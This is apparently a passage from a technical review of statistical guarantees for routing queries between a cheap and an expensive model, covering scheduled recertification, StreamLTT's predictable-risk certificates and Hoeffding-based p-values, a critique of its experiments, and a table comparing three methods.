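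A second version restarts at fixed times. Each restart withdraws all certificates, and the system releases nothing until it has certified a threshold again. Khosravi and Huo suggest restarting every 1,000 to 2,000 queries under moderate shift, and they estimate that each recertification takes about 100 to 400 queries. That estimate may be realistic for loose limits such as 30%. With a 5% limit and 15 thresholds, the published bet would need about 2,500 queries without a failure after the first restart. The next restart would come before then, so the router would never use the cheap model again.

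The basic guarantee can also fail between restarts, because it still assumes that no safe threshold becomes unsafe within each period. An operator could instead run the risk monitor described earlier on the current threshold and withdraw the certificate when the monitor raises an alarm.

### Certifying traffic that has already arrived

Learn then Test assumes that each threshold has one fixed risk and that the calibration queries are independent. *StreamLTT* (Xu and Lu, 2026) addresses live traffic, where related queries arrive together and the risk changes over time, so it is unclear which risk a test should certify.

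They use the average predictable risk. For query n, the predictable risk is the probability of a loss given everything known just before the outcome:

p_n = E[L_n | everything known before outcome n]

StreamLTT certifies the average of p_1 to p_N. If queries are independent draws from one fixed distribution, this average equals the ordinary risk. Otherwise, it is the average risk the router faced on those N queries.

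The advantage of this definition is that L_n − p_n always averages zero given the past, however strongly the queries depend on each other. Sums of such differences obey the same kind of concentration bound as sums of independent ones. For a loss between 0 and 1 with a measured average of R̂ below α, the p-value is

p = exp(−2N(α − R̂)²)

The operator fixes a list of thresholds in advance, records the loss each would have incurred on every query, and applies Holm's correction. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified threshold has an average predictable risk of at most α, so the operator can choose any of them.

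With 15 thresholds, α = 5% and δ = 10%, the first threshold to pass after 10,000 queries must have a measured loss of about 3.4% or less. With 1,000 queries, no threshold can pass even if the cheap model never fails. Xu and Lu also give a test based on a normal approximation, which would accept a measured loss of up to about 4.5% after 10,000 queries. That test is valid only as N grows and requires accurate estimates of how much the losses vary.

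These tests average over all queries, so they certify whole-traffic risk. To certify routed risk instead, an operator could count each unrouted query as a loss of α, which gives the same condition as LEC's linear constraint.

The certificate covers only the N queries that have already arrived. If an operator uses a threshold in July because it passed on traffic from January to June, the theorem does not bound its risk in July. Extending the guarantee to July requires a second assumption, that the risk will be no higher than it was from January to June.

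Xu and Lu tested StreamLTT on seven forecasting datasets covering energy use, road traffic and weather, with seven kinds of error and 2,000 repetitions of each combination. With δ at 10%, the version based on a normal approximation certified at least one unsafe policy in 9.0% of repetitions on average. Its riskiest certified policy was on average 0.9 points below the limit, compared with 1.2 points for the finite-sample version and 3.0 for ordinary Learn then Test.

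They attribute most of this improvement to the new definition of risk, but the tests do not support that explanation. StreamLTT's finite-sample p-value has the plain Hoeffding form. One rival method was the Hoeffding–Bentkus test, which Kotte notes is never weaker than the plain Hoeffding test. Given the same losses and correction, the rival should certify at least as many policies, but its riskiest certified policy was much further below the limit. The methods may have used different data, so the results are weak evidence of how much a router would gain. None of the experiments involved language models.

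### How the promises differ

| | Adaptive conformal inference | Conformal Selective Acting | StreamLTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Average whole-traffic risk | Error rate among all routed queries so far | Average predictable risk of every certified threshold |
| When the limit holds | Over long runs of labelled queries, with an excess of at most (1 + γ)/(γT) | At every moment, with probability at least 1 − 2δ and a margin that shrinks with the number of routed queries | For the N queries already observed, with probability at least 1 − δ |
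| Main assumptions | Loss is at most α when nothing goes to the cheap model; labels are prompt | Looser thresholds are never safer; safe thresholds stay safe | Fixed list of thresholds; bounded losses |
| Labels needed | Outcomes of routed queries, or a random audit | The cheap model's outcome on every query, or a random audit | The cheap model's outcome on every query |
| What happens if risk rises | The threshold tightens gradually | The threshold stays in use until a restart | Nothing changes until the operator certifies again |

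Of the three, only the feedback rule automatically tightens the threshold after a harmful shift, but it does not limit routed risk. An operator could run it with CSA and use the stricter of the two thresholds for each query. The limit on average whole-traffic risk would still hold, because a stricter threshold can only remove failures and the identity does not depend on how the router made its decisions. CSA's limit on routed risk would hold as long as its assumptions did. If a certified threshold became unsafe, routed risk could stay above α until the monitor raised an alarm, but the feedback rule would still limit average whole-traffic risk.
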